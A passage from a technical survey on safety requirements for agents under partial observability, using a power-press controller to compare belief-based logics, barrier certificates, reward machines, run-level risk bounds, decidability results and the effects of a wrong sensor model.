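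A complete record of a run, including its states and beliefs, either satisfies a formula or does not. The agent has no record of the states, so the paper uses the beliefs, actions and observations to compute, in two stages, a probability that the run satisfies the formula.

1. Replace each state predicate with the weaker statement that the belief gives it a probability above zero. If the beliefs fail even this version of the formula, the answer is zero.
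2. Otherwise, list every path through the states that fits the observations, and add up the probabilities of the paths that satisfy the formula.

A formula with only belief predicates always gets 0 or 1. For a press stroke after one clear reading, "the probability of a hand was at most 1%" gets 1, and "no hand was inside" gets 0.994. The second stage uses all the observations, including later ones. If the controller reads "clear" and then "occupied" in the same cycle, the probability that a hand was inside at the first reading is 21%, although the controller's belief at that time was 0.564%.

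This procedure covers only *co-safe* formulas, meaning those that a finite part of a run can confirm. "The controller never starts above 1%" is not co-safe, since it could always fail later. "The controller does not start above 1% until the shift ends" is co-safe, and it is probably enough for a real press.

A logic that mentions only states and actions cannot require an agent to look, because two controllers that start the press in the same cycles, with hands in the same places, satisfy exactly the same formulas even if one took readings and the other had no sensor. *Distribution Temporal Logic* makes a narrower comparison with POCTL*, an earlier logic for systems with hidden states. POCTL* can compare the probability of a set of paths with a constant, but it cannot compare the probabilities of two hypotheses with each other or express entropy, which is not a linear function of the belief.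 A simple 1% limit can be written without entropy or a comparison between hypotheses.

Logicians had combined knowledge and probability much earlier. Fagin and Halpern's *Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (1994) uses an operator K for what an agent knows and adds a term w(φ) for the probability that the agent gives to φ. In this notation, the press rule requires w(no hand) ≥ 0.99 before every stroke. Formulas can include linear inequalities such as w(φ) > w(ψ), so they can compare hypotheses, but again they cannot express entropy. The logic also handles several agents, so it can express that one agent knows what probability another gives to a fact. Distribution temporal logic has a single belief and no operator for knowledge, but it has the temporal operators that Fagin and Halpern's basic language lacks.

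### Proving that a belief stays within limits

The controller can check its belief at each step, but a designer wants to know before the press runs that no future belief will break the requirement. Computing every reachable belief is usually impossible. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* avoids this computation by borrowing the *barrier certificate* from control engineering. A barrier certificate is a function B of time and belief that meets three conditions.

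1. B is negative at every possible initial belief.
2. B is positive at every belief that breaks the requirement.
3. No action and observation can increase B from one step to the next.

The proof is that B starts below zero and never rises, so it never becomes positive, and the belief never reaches a value that breaks the requirement. The paper's theorem covers one chosen time step. To cover a whole run, the second condition must hold at every step.

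For the press, B can be as simple as −1 for beliefs that meet the 1% limit and +1 for those that break it. If the controller starts a stroke only when the estimated probability of a hand in the press is at or below 1%, and no reading arrives during the stroke, every step leads to a belief where B is −1. But if the sensor keeps running during the stroke, an "occupied" reading can follow the clear one and raise the estimated probability that the press is closing on a hand to 21%. No certificate exists in that case, because the third condition must hold for every possible observation, however unlikely.

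Finding a certificate for a larger model takes a computer search. The belief update is a ratio of two linear functions, so if B is a polynomial, each condition requires some other polynomial never to be negative. A solver can prove this by writing that polynomial as a sum of squares. If the solver finds nothing, the requirement may still hold. The paper also suggests searching in parallel for a separate certificate for each action, but this gains little as stated. Each certificate must not increase under any action, so any one of them would be enough.

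*Barrier Functions for Multiagent-POMDPs with DTL Specifications* (2020) connects the two ideas by using barrier functions to keep the shared belief of several agents inside the sets that a distribution temporal logic formula defines. The barrier function h is positive inside the allowed set and zero at its edge. It may fall at each step, but only by less than its current value, so it can approach zero without crossing it. This is more flexible than a certificate whose value may never get worse.

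### Separating safety from looking and moving

An agent with a belief requirement often has to gather information before it can do anything useful. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) argue in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* that a single planner handles this badly, because avoiding danger requires very frequent small corrections while gathering information requires planning far ahead. They split the work among three controllers.

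- The reference controller steers towards the goal as if the average of the belief were the robot's true position.
- The information-gathering controller changes that command as little as possible while making the belief narrower. It uses a *Lyapunov function*, a number that is positive while the belief is too spread out and that each command must reduce on average. The robot learns this function by trial and error in simulation.
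- The safety filter then makes the smallest further change that keeps most of the belief out of the unsafe region.

The belief consists of thousands of *particles*, which are sampled guesses at the true state. Entropy can't measure how spread out they are, because 2,000 equally weighted particles have the same computed entropy whether they lie close together or far apart. Vahs and colleagues instead use a statistical method called conformal prediction to calculate how large a circle around the particles' average must be to contain the true state with, say, 99% probability.

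They ran 100 simulations in each of two settings. In the first, a robot on a line gets its best position readings at the edge of the unsafe region. In the second, a robot on a plane measures its distance to an antenna. The last row of the table shows the better of two existing planners that search a tree of possible futures.

| Controllers | Line: reached goal | Line: stayed safe | Line: both | Plane: reached goal | Plane: stayed safe | Plane: both |
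|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 51% | 100% | 51% | 53% | 37% | 33% |
| Reference and safety | 51% | 100% | 51% | 5% | 98% | 5% |
| Reference and information | 100% | 3% | 3% | 97% | 41% | 40% |
| All three | 99% | 100% | 99% | 95% | 98% | 95% |
| Tree search | 66% | 79% | 56% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The middle rows are the most informative. With the safety filter alone, the robot on the plane stays out of danger but gets stuck, because it never learns enough to pass the unsafe region. Without the filter, the robot on the line goes to the edge for a good reading and nearly always crosses it. The comparison with tree search is less direct, since those planners solved a different problem from the new method's by limiting an average cost based on distance.

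In a third scenario, the robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls. Letting it put off gathering information cut its average path from about 7.2 to 3.1 metres, but also cut the share of safe runs from 97% to 89%. Vahs and colleagues also tested the method on a floating platform that imitates weightlessness, using 8,000 particles and making 50 safety corrections a second. The platform located itself by hitting the walls and passed through a narrow corridor to its goal.

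The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It limits the risk in each interval between measurements, so the proven probability of staying safe over M intervals is only (1 − δ)ᴹ, where δ is the risk allowed per interval. In the bumping task δ had to be 10%, because otherwise the robot would not move. A full run of ten seconds has 50 measurements, which gives a guarantee of about 0.5%, although the robot stayed safe in 87% to 97% of runs. Keeping the total risk to 1% over 50 intervals would require δ to be about 0.02%. (The formula printed in the paper gives 8.8%, because it uses the total risk where it should use one minus that risk.)

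The proof also assumes that a new measurement never turns an acceptable belief into an unacceptable one. Vahs and colleagues report that they never saw this happen. This would happen routinely with the press, because a single "occupied" reading can raise the probability of a hand from 0.564% to 21%. The safety filter can also block the move that would provide information, leaving the robot stuck. They have the robot change direction when the Lyapunov function stops falling, which worked in their test but is not guaranteed to work.

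### Requirements with memory

Some requirements depend on what happened earlier. Suppose after a hand enters the press, nobody may start it again until an inspector has checked for objects left between the dies. This has the form "never B after A", and a small automaton can track it. The automaton begins in the state "no hand since the last inspection", moves to "hand since the last inspection" when a hand enters, and records a violation if the press starts in that second state. But the controller cannot see whether a hand enters, so it cannot be sure which state the automaton is in.

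Applying the threshold to each proposition separately does not account for how probability accumulates over cycles. After a clear reading, the probability of a hand is 0.564%, which is below the 1% threshold, so the controller records "no hand" and moves on. After 20 such cycles in a row, it still records that no hand has been inside, but the probability that there has been at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00564)²⁰, or 10.7%. This probability passes 1% after only two cycles.

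Adding up the small probabilities corrects this case but fails in another. If the controller takes 20 readings in a single cycle with a dirty sensor that repeats its first answer, the same calculation gives 10.7% again. The right answer is 0.564%, because the hand was either there for all 20 readings or for none. The controller has to distinguish separate possible errors from one error repeated.

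*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for agents that learn by trial and error. A *reward machine* is an automaton that reads which propositions are true at each step and gives rewards based on them. Most earlier work assumed that the agent could tell without error which propositions were true. The paper compares three ways of coping when it can't.

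Thresholding treats each proposition as true if its probability is above one half. In one test, an agent with only a forward-facing camera must drive past a traffic light to fetch a package. The agent learns to reverse through the junction. It cannot see the light while reversing, and the light is red less than half the time, so under thresholding the agent concludes that it has not run a red light.

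Independent updating keeps a probability for each state of the automaton but treats every step as a separate chance. In another test, a mining robot digs at a spot that it believes has a 30% chance of containing gold. Its belief that it has found gold rises to 51% after two digs and to 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs, although the spot either has gold or doesn't. The robot keeps digging there. A cleaning robot makes the same mistake about three chores, each with a one in three chance of already being done. It waits outside the kitchen, and after ten steps it is 98% sure that any given chore is done.

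These methods sometimes work. Independent updating handled the traffic light correctly, and thresholding worked in the kitchen because it treated every chore as unfinished. But neither is reliable when the relationship between the errors is unknown.

The remedy is to treat the automaton's state as part of the hidden state. Li and colleagues prove that the whole problem is equivalent to a POMDP whose states each pair a world state with an automaton state. The press controller would track the four combinations of whether a hand is inside now and whether one has been inside since the last inspection. The ordinary belief update over these pairs gives the right answer in both press examples, as long as the model also describes how the sensor's errors repeat.

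Later evidence has to be able to change the verdict on earlier steps, so better estimates of the individual propositions would not be enough. Li and colleagues show this with a world that is permanently in one of two equally likely states, with proposition A true in one and false in the other. Each observation has an even chance of revealing the state. After one uninformative observation, the probability that A has been true should be 50%. If the next observation reveals that A is false, the probability should drop to zero. Under independent updating it stays at 50% whatever the new estimate is, because the automaton has no transition back from "A has been true".

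For problems too large to model exactly, Li and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the automaton's state directly from the history. In three test environments, including the traffic light and the kitchen, agents that used these networks did nearly as well as agents that could see the true propositions. Networks with memory but no automaton made little progress. Training needs examples labelled with the automaton's true state, and Li and colleagues note that some transitions may be very rare in the data. This is a drawback for safety requirements, because the rare transitions are likely to be the violations.

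Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, learn the automaton itself from noisy records. In their example, 2 of the 108 cells in an office have a coffee machine, and a sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not one is there. When the sensor reports a coffee machine, the probability that one is there is only 65%, because so few cells have one. Their agents did about as well as agents with hand-written automata. But their belief update has the same form as independent updating and uses only the current sensor output for each proposition, so it can produce the same error as in the mining robot example wherever the truth at one step is correlated with the truth at another. They also assume that the agent learns for certain when a task has ended and whether it succeeded, information a human supervisor might provide.

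### When the belief and the world disagree

Even when an agent computes its belief correctly, the belief can meet the requirement written over it while the actual state violates the original requirement. For example, in every cycle a press might take one reading and then start, whatever the reading was. The 1,000 strokes divide as follows.

| | No hand inside | Hand inside |
|---|---|---|
| Belief within the 1% limit | 882 | 5 |
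| Belief above the 1% limit | 18 | 95 |

The five strokes in the top right injure someone even though they meet the belief requirement. The 18 in the bottom left are harmless but violate it. A controller that obeys the limit removes the whole bottom row, so the five injuries still happen and 18 good parts are lost. The controller cannot identify the five strokes in advance because its belief is 0.564% in all 887 cases. That figure is right only as an average, and only if the model is correct.

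*Distribution Temporal Logic* reports a wider gap. In 250 simulated runs, a robot had to find survivors in two rooms and move them to safety, using sensors with a 10% false alarm rate. One strategy stayed in a room until the entropy of the robot's belief was low. The computed probability that these runs satisfied the formula averaged 99.2%, but all the survivors were safe at the end in only 91.6% of them. For a simpler strategy that switched rooms on a timetable, the figures were 85.5% and 86%. The two measures are not identical, because a run can satisfy the formula before its last step, while the success rate counts only where the survivors are at the end. The paper treats the figures as close enough to make the computed probability a useful measure of performance. For a safety requirement the difference is large, since fewer than one failure would be expected in 100 runs at the computed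 probability, and more than eight at the observed success rate.

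## Bounding the probability that the true state violates the requirement

A limit on the controller's belief affects injuries only indirectly. A designer can instead limit injuries directly, by choosing a policy that keeps the probability of the press starting on a hand below a set bound. This bound applies to the true state, so it covers strokes where the sensor missed a hand. The designer has to calculate this probability from the model before the run starts, because a run shows only whether a violation happened, not how probable it was.

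### Risk per cycle, per stroke and per run

A *per-step bound* limits the probability of a violation in each cycle, whether or not the press starts. A *per-action bound* limits the probability that a hand is inside, given that the press starts. A *run-level bound* limits the probability of at least one violation in the whole run. The table gives all three figures for a controller that skips the cycle after any "occupied" reading, over a run of 1,000 independent cycles.

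| Clear readings required | Risk per cycle | Risk per stroke | At least one violation in the run | Strokes in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | 0.5% | 0.564% | 99.3% | 887 |
| two | 0.025% | 0.029% | 22% | 865 |
| three | 0.00125% | 0.0015% | 1.24% | 847 |
| four | 0.00006% | 0.00008% | 0.06% | 830 |

With one clear reading per cycle, the probability of at least one violation in 1,000 cycles is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. A second clear reading cuts the risk per cycle by a factor of 20, but still leaves a 22% chance of a violation over the 1,000 cycles. Reducing that chance to 1% requires a risk per cycle of about one in 100,000, which three clear readings narrowly fail to achieve.

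A controller can meet a per-step bound by staying idle in most cycles. For example, a press controller might take no readings and start a stroke in one cycle out of 20, picked at random. If 10% of those strokes close on a hand, the controller violates the requirement in only 0.5% of all cycles. A per-action bound rules this out because idle cycles don't count towards it.

The probability of at least one violation never exceeds the sum of the risks in the individual cycles, even if the cycles are dependent. For two clear readings that sum is 25%, close to the actual 22%. But when cycles are dependent, the true probability can be far below the sum. Suppose the sensor misses every hand on one day in twenty and none on the other days, with 1,000 cycles a day. After one clear reading the risk per cycle is still 0.5%, and the average is still five injuries a day, but only 5% of days have any. Under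 a daily run-level bound, this sensor is about 20 times safer than the original, even though on a bad day the press would close on about 100 hands unless somebody stopped it.

If the press ran forever at a fixed risk per cycle, it would eventually injure someone with probability 1. A controller can still meet a run-level bound over an endless run by steadily reducing the risk per cycle. If the risk in cycle k is at most 0.6% divided by k², the total over all cycles stays below 1%. To meet this limit, the controller needs one clear reading in the first cycle, six in the thousandth and eleven in the millionth. Even when it needs eleven, the press starts in 72% of cycles. The calculation assumes that all the readings are independent. This schedule also spreads the risk very unevenly, since over half of it falls on whoever is at the press in the first cycle.

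### Computing a policy that meets a run-level bound

*Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues, 2023) shows how to find a productive policy while bounding the probability that the true state violates the requirement. The paper expresses the requirement in a temporal logic for finite runs.

1. Translate the requirement into an automaton that reads the true states of the run and ends in an accepting state exactly when the run meets the requirement.
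2. Build a *product POMDP* by adding the automaton's state to the hidden state, as with reward machines. For the press, this adds a record of whether a violation has happened.
3. Add a reward of 1 for a run that ends in an accepting state and 0 for any other run. The expected value of this reward is the probability of meeting the requirement.
4. Look for the policy that maximises expected production while keeping that expected value at 1 − δ or more, where δ is the run-level bound.

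Wang and colleagues also use an automaton, but theirs reads the agent's beliefs, so the agent always knows which state the automaton is in. In the product POMDP, the press controller can't be sure whether a violation has happened.

The constraint makes the last step hard, so Kalagarla and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty λ for violating the requirement. An ordinary POMDP solver finds the best policy for a given λ. If that policy violates the requirement too often, the algorithm raises λ, and otherwise it lowers λ. After K rounds, it returns a probability distribution over the K policies. The agent draws one policy from this distribution before the run starts and follows it throughout.

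Choosing between rules by lottery can increase output while keeping the risk within the bound. Suppose a run lasts one cycle, the bound is 0.1%, and the controller can require either one clear reading or two. Requiring one gives an average of 0.887 strokes and a risk of 0.5%, while requiring two gives 0.865 strokes and a risk of 0.025%. If the penalty for a violation is 4 strokes, requiring one reading is better, and if it is 5, requiring two is better. Changing the penalty only switches the controller between these two rules, so it can't produce a risk of exactly 0.1%. A lottery that requires one reading about 16% of the time and two otherwise can, and it gives slightly more strokes than always requiring two.

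The theorem's guarantee is approximate, since the probability of meeting the requirement may fall short of 1 − δ. The shortfall has two parts. One shrinks as the designer allows larger penalties. The other is at least 2.96/√K, where K is the number of rounds, so reducing it to 1% takes about 88,000 rounds. Even 1% is as large as many bounds a designer would want to impose. This shortfall is a worst case, and the algorithm estimates the violation rate of every policy it finds, so a designer can check the lottery's violation rate instead of relying on the theorem.

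Choosing the policy by lottery is a bigger worry for safety, because the bound holds only on average over the draw. For a run of 1,000 cycles and a bound of 1%, the controller could require four clear readings with probability 99.06% and one clear reading with probability 0.94%. The overall probability of a violation is then 1%, but in about one run in 106 the controller draws the one-reading policy, and an injury is then almost certain. Kalagarla and colleagues show how to reduce the lottery to at most three policies, but a lottery between two is enough to cause this problem.

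A run-level bound also stops protecting anyone after the first violation. Once the press has injured an operator, the automaton stays in its "violated" state, and no later action can change the probability that this run meets the requirement. If the controller detects the injury and the run continues, the policy that maximises production will start the press in every remaining cycle. A designer can avoid this by ending the run at the first violation, or by bounding the expected number of violations instead of the probability of at least one.

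### What an algorithm can decide

Kalagarla and colleagues assume that runs have a finite expected length. If the number of steps has a fixed limit, the agent can have only finitely many histories, so an algorithm can in principle compare all its policies. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) state in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* that, with such a limit, deciding whether some policy achieves a given total reward is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve such a problem using memory polynomial in the problem's size, but known methods can take exponential time.

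Without a time limit, it is undecidable whether some policy meets a given bound, meaning no algorithm answers the question correctly for every POMDP. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2020) traces this to older results on probabilistic automata, which are in effect POMDPs where the agent sees nothing. Chatterjee and colleagues note that the question stays undecidable for agents with finite memory. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) explains that the proofs concern finite sequences of actions, which an agent can carry out with finite memory.

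If a requirement only forbids bad states, however, Bertrand and colleagues prove that an algorithm can calculate the best achievable probability of avoiding them to any chosen precision, in every POMDP. *An algorithmic approximation of the infimum reachability probability for Probabilistic Finite Automata* (2010) had already proved this for agents without observations. The newer proof, for a precision of ε, goes roughly like this.

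1. Find the winning region, the belief supports from which the agent can avoid the bad states with certainty.
2. Explore the beliefs that can follow from the initial one. Stop at any belief that gives such a support a probability of at least 1 − ε, because from there the agent can keep the remaining risk to ε.
3. From any other belief, every policy reaches a bad state with at least some fixed probability β. A run therefore cannot go on forever through such beliefs, except with probability zero.
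4. As the exploration gets deeper, almost every run has either reached a bad state or stopped, so the upper and lower estimates of the best probability come together.

The algorithm always finishes, but β can be extremely small. For a model with five states and a precision of 1%, the formula in the proof gives a β of about 10⁻¹⁷³, so the theorem gives no useful information about the running time.

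An algorithm can calculate the lowest achievable risk as precisely as one likes, but it can't always decide whether that risk meets a bound. If the risk is 0.5% or 1.5%, a good enough approximation shows which side of a 1% bound it is on. But if it is exactly 1%, no approximation can show whether the bound is met, and no general method can recognise that case. An engineer can avoid this problem by asking for a small margin.

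The results for reaching a goal are much worse. Fijalkow and colleagues recall that no algorithm can tell whether the best probability of reaching a goal is above 2/3 or below 1/3, even when one of the two is known to be true. The table covers POMDPs with no time limit.

| Can the agent… | Avoid a bad state | Reach a goal |
|---|---|---|
| …do it with probability 1? | decidable | decidable |
| …get arbitrarily close to probability 1? | decidable | undecidable |
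| …do it with probability at least p? | undecidable | undecidable |
| Best probability to a chosen precision | computable | not computable |

The first two questions have the same answer when the requirement is to avoid a bad state. Bertrand and colleagues derive this from a lemma in *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024). In a model with n states, if every policy has some chance of reaching the bad state, that chance is at least ν to the power 2ⁿ − 1, where ν is the smallest non-zero probability in the model. So either some policy is perfectly safe, or no policy can reduce the risk below a fixed positive level. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern for safety when the designer knows only a range for each transition probability, in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*.

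The goal column matters for the press because the safest policy is never to start it. A useful requirement therefore adds a goal, such as "and eventually finish an order of 800 parts", and the problem becomes reaching that goal without a violation on the way. Fijalkow and colleagues identify a class of POMDPs where an algorithm can approximate the highest achievable probability of doing this. In this class, the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. A single press cycle belongs to the class because the hand doesn't move while the controller takes readings, but a sequence of cycles doesn't, because the action and observation don't determine whether the next cycle begins with a hand inside.

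In practice, it makes sense to state the bound for a shift or for the machine's service life. This makes the problem decidable and fixes the number of cycles over which risk can accumulate.

### What the agent believes when it acts

A per-action bound doesn't mention the agent's belief, but it does limit it. Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, work out how, as a probabilistic counterpart to the knowledge of preconditions principle. They consider a finite set of runs with known probabilities, an agent that always knows the time, and an action α that the agent takes at most once per run. (Actions that recur can be numbered, as in "the third stroke".) Their *probabilistic constraint* is that a condition φ must hold with probability at least p, given that the agent takes α:

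Pr(φ holds when the agent takes α | the agent takes α) ≥ p

The agent's belief in φ is the probability of φ given its local state.

The paper's main example, adapted from Halpern and Tuttle, has two agents, Alice and Bob, who want to fire together. Each message between them gets lost with probability 0.1. When Alice has the order to fire, she sends Bob two messages and then fires two rounds later, whatever happens. Bob fires at the same time if he has received at least one message. In between, he sends Alice a "Yes" or a "No" to say whether he will fire. The requirement is that when Alice fires, Bob also fires with probability at least 0.95. Both of her messages get lost with probability 0.01, so Bob fires with her with probability 0.99.

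| What Alice receives | Probability | Her belief that Bob will fire |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
| nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.009 | 0 |

In the last row, Alice fires although she is certain that Bob will not. The protocol still meets the requirement comfortably.

Zamir and Moses show that an agent that randomises can violate the constraint even if it acts only when its belief in φ is at least p. In their counterexample, an agent takes α or some other action with probability ½ each, and φ is the condition "the agent is not taking α". Just before the choice, the agent gives φ a probability of ½, so its belief in φ is ½ whenever it takes α, even though φ is always false in those cases.

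*Local-state independence* means that, in each local state, whether φ holds is independent of whether the agent takes α. Under this condition, taking α only when the agent's belief in φ is at least p is provably enough to satisfy the constraint. The condition always holds if the agent's local state determines whether it takes α, or if φ depends only on what has happened so far.

Whether a hand is inside the press now depends only on what has already happened, so the controller can decide at random whether to start without making its belief misleading. Random decisions can make the belief misleading when the requirement is about the near future. Suppose the press must not start if a hand is about to enter, and operators reach in to straighten the part after 2% of starts, but never in cycles that the controller skips. If the controller tosses a fair coin to decide whether to start, the probability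 before the toss that a hand is about to enter is 1%. This meets a 1% belief threshold, yet a hand enters after 2% of starts. Calculating the belief after the toss, when the controller knows whether it will start, fixes this.

Their main theorem is that, under the same independence condition, the agent's average belief in φ when it takes α equals the probability that φ holds when it takes α. The proof groups the runs in which the agent takes α according to its local state ℓ at that moment:

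Pr(φ | α) = Σ Pr(ℓ | α) · Pr(φ | ℓ, α) = Σ Pr(ℓ | α) · Pr(φ | ℓ)

The first equality is the law of total probability, and it relies on the agent taking α only once per run, so that each run falls into one group. The second uses independence to drop α from the condition. The result is the agent's average belief, where the belief it holds in each local state is weighted by how often it takes α there.

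For Alice the average is 0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0, or 0.99, as it should be. For a press that takes one reading and then always starts, the belief that no hand is inside is 99.4% on 887 of 1,000 strokes and 16% on the other 113. The average is 90%, the proportion of cycles without a hand.

A per-action bound is therefore equivalent to a requirement on the agent's average belief. A belief threshold is stricter because it applies the same limit to every action. The theorem implies that an agent that satisfies the constraint must at some point have a belief of at least p. Zamir and Moses prove that this can happen as rarely as one likes.

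In their construction with p = 0.99, a hidden bit is 1 with probability 0.99, and φ is "the bit is 1". The agent always acts, so φ holds with probability 0.99 when it does. Before acting, it receives one of two messages. In one run out of 1,000, it receives a message that is sent only when the bit is 1, so it is certain of φ. In all other runs it receives the other message, and its belief in φ is 0.989/0.999, or just under 0.99. The agent thus satisfies the constraint even though its belief is below the threshold in 99.9% of runs.

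In this example the belief is only just below the threshold, and Zamir and Moses show that it cannot often be far below. If φ holds with probability at least 1 − δε when the agent acts, then with probability at least 1 − δ its belief in φ is at least 1 − ε. Otherwise the belief would fall short of certainty by more than ε in more than a fraction δ of cases, and the average shortfall would exceed δε, the most the assumption allows. When δ equals ε, this means that if φ holds with probability at least 1 − ε², then with probability at least 1 − ε the agent's belief is at least 1 − ε. Zamir and Moses say that such an agent "probably approximately knows" φ, which gives their paper its title.

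For a press that meets a 1% bound per stroke, ε is 0.1, so on at least 90% of strokes the controller assigns a probability of at most 10% to a hand being in the press. Other choices of δ and ε give other limits. For example, at most 2% of strokes can happen when the controller considers a hand more likely than not to be there.

The same reasoning applies to a whole run. If the controller starts the press when the probability of a hand is at least x, the chance of a violation in that run is then at least x. If the probability of a violation during a run must be at most δ, the controller can start the press at such a moment in at most a fraction δ/x of runs. For example, if δ is 1% and the probability of a hand after an "occupied" reading is 84%, the controller can start the press straight after that reading in no more than 1.2% of runs.

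### Starting the press on an "occupied" reading

Zamir and Moses point out that an agent lowers its success rate whenever it acts on a low belief. If Alice holds her fire after a "No", the probability that Bob fires when she does rises from 0.99 to 0.99/0.991 ≈ 0.99899. She loses nothing, because Bob would not have fired in those runs.

An agent that maximises output has the opposite incentive, because any gap between its actual risk and its bound is room for more output. After one clear reading, 0.564% of strokes are on a hand. If the bound is 1% per stroke, the controller can also start on a fraction q of the 113 "occupied" readings in every 1,000 cycles, of which 95 are real hands and 18 are false alarms. The bound requires

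(5 + 95q) / (887 + 113q) ≤ 0.01

which allows q to be up to 4.1%. The controller would then start the press on about one "occupied" reading in 24, each time with an 84% probability that a hand is inside. The number of injuries per 1,000 cycles rises from 5 to 8.9. In return, the press makes 0.7 more good parts, so each of these parts costs more than five injuries.

A better optimiser would take a second reading after an "occupied" one. If the second reading is clear, the probability of a hand is 21%, and the controller can start the press in up to 85% of these cases while staying within the 1% bound. Per 1,000 cycles, that yields 15 more good parts for about four more injuries. This is a far better ratio of good parts to injuries, but the controller still starts the press in about 19 of those cycles despite the 21% probability of a hand.

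It can be reasonable to let an agent occasionally take a large risk. Suppose a rover runs short of power in 10% of its runs. It can then cross a ledge to a charger, with a 2% chance of falling, or stay where it is, with a 10% chance of being lost. A belief threshold of 1% forbids both. A run-level bound of 1% permits the crossing, which adds only 0.2 percentage points to the risk of the whole run. The bound lets a designer compare risks at different times and allow more risk where it does the most good. Smith's guard Pete is in a similar position, since both the lifts and the stairs are likely to fail.

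The press example is different because the controller could skip the cycle. The bound allows it to start on an "occupied" reading because it behaves well in other cycles, but that does not protect the operator whose hand is in the press during this one. Courts apply the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt to each case separately. If the law required only that 99% of convicted people be guilty, a court with enough clear-cut cases could convict a few defendants whom it believed to be innocent. Hardly anyone would accept that, even if the overall error rate were the same as in a court that never did so.

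A bound set only at the start also makes replanning difficult. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that the best policy under such a constraint may not be the best one for the rest of the run after a given history. Whether the controller may start after an "occupied" reading depends on how often it would have started after a "clear" reading, even though that reading did not occur. An agent that replans during the run can't tell from its present situation how much of the allowed risk is left. If in every cycle it allowed itself a new 1% risk for the rest of the run and used it all immediately, the probability of at least one injury in 1,000 cycles would be 99.996%.

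The alternative is to apply the constraint again at every point. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) requires a policy to remain acceptable after every history that can occur, as if the process restarted there. For the press, suppose the chance of a violation in the remaining cycles must stay at or below 1%, whatever the readings so far. At the start of the run, this is the ordinary run-level bound. After an "occupied" reading, the controller may not start a stroke, because that stroke alone has an 84% chance of violating the requirement. The constraint also rules out a lottery that sometimes picks a reckless policy, if the result of the draw counts as part of the history. It still protects operators after a first injury.

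This makes good policies harder to compute. In an ordinary constrained process with visible states, a policy that depends only on the current state can be optimal, and algorithms can find it efficiently. Under the stricter constraint, such policies can be worse than ones that use the history, and finding even an approximately best one is NP-hard. But *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* gives an efficient method for finding nearly optimal policies that use the history. The press controller cannot see the state, so a designer would have to apply the method to the controller's beliefs, and there may be very many of them.

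The stricter constraint also doesn't work for the rover. Once the rover is short of power, every option carries a risk of at least 2%, so no policy can satisfy the constraint after every history. The constraint therefore rules out the whole mission because of a shortage that happens in one run in ten. A sensible requirement would treat two cases differently. Where the agent has a harmless option, such as skipping a cycle, it should not be allowed to start when a hand is probably present, however much of its risk allowance is left. Where every option is dangerous, it should take the least dangerous one, and the run-level bound should limit how often it gets into that position.

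## What the guarantees are worth when the sensor model is wrong

Suppose that one hand in twenty wears a glove, and that the press's sensor always detects a bare hand but never a gloved one. Its miss rate is still 5%, as the controller's model assumes, so testing single readings would not reveal the problem. But if the first reading misses a hand, every later one will too. After two clear readings, the controller calculates a 0.029% probability that a hand is present, when the true probability is 0.575%, about 20 times as high. The second clear reading slightly raises the true probability, because the sensor sometimes gives a false alarm when the space is empty but never responds to a gloved hand.

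| Clear readings required | Risk per stroke, believed | Risk per stroke, actual | Violation in 1,000 cycles, believed | Violation in 1,000 cycles, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | 0.564% | 0.564% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| two | 0.029% | 0.575% | 22% | 99.3% |
| three | 0.0015% | 0.587% | 1.24% | 99.3% |
| four | 0.00008% | 0.599% | 0.06% | 99.3% |

Gloves make no difference to the knowledge requirement, because this press never starts under it. A belief requirement with a 0.1% threshold fails, but the controller logs a belief below that threshold at every stroke, so an inspector who relies on the same sensor model finds nothing wrong.

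A run-level bound refers to the true state, but the designer calculates it from the same faulty model. Its advantage is that it predicts how often injuries happen. With two clear readings, the model predicts one injury in 4,000 cycles, but the press would cause one in 200, so accident reports would soon show that the model is wrong.

### Calibration and selection

A belief is *calibrated* if an event happens in a fraction p of the cases where the belief gives it probability p. After one clear reading, the controller's 0.564% probability that a hand is inside is calibrated with or without gloves, because a hand is inside in 5 of every 887 such cycles. After two clear readings, its belief is badly miscalibrated.

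Being right on average over all cases is a weaker property, and it may not hold over the cases in which the agent chooses to act. Suppose the true probability that a hand is present after a clear reading is 1% on both the day and night shifts, but the controller misjudges the lighting and computes 0.2% by day and 1.8% by night. If the shifts are equally long, its average estimate is correct. But if it starts the press only when its estimate is below 0.5%, it runs only by day, when every stroke carries five times the risk it calculates, and skips all the night cycles, whose overestimates made the average correct.

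Calibration at every level of belief prevents this failure, but it is not enough if something other than the belief influences which cases come up. Suppose one operator in twenty always wears gloves and the others never do. After a clear reading, the probability of a hand is 10.2% for that operator and zero for everybody else, which still gives 0.564% overall. The sensor never stops the press for a gloved hand, so the press starts in 982 of every 1,000 of this operator's cycles, compared with 882 for the others.

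If a scheduler moves work to whichever station produces the most strokes, it will favour the gloved operator, even with no information about gloves, because the stroke count rises when the sensor misses hands. As work shifts to that operator, the risk per stroke can rise to 18 times the controller's estimate.

Zamir and Moses proved that an agent's average belief when it acts equals its success rate. Their theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the agent computes its beliefs from the true probabilities of the runs, and the scheduler has changed those probabilities.

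### Intervals instead of single probabilities

A designer can at least account for the error from limited data. An *interval POMDP* gives a range for each probability in the sensor model, where an ordinary POMDP gives one number. Scarbro and Mangal build a shield from such a model in four steps.

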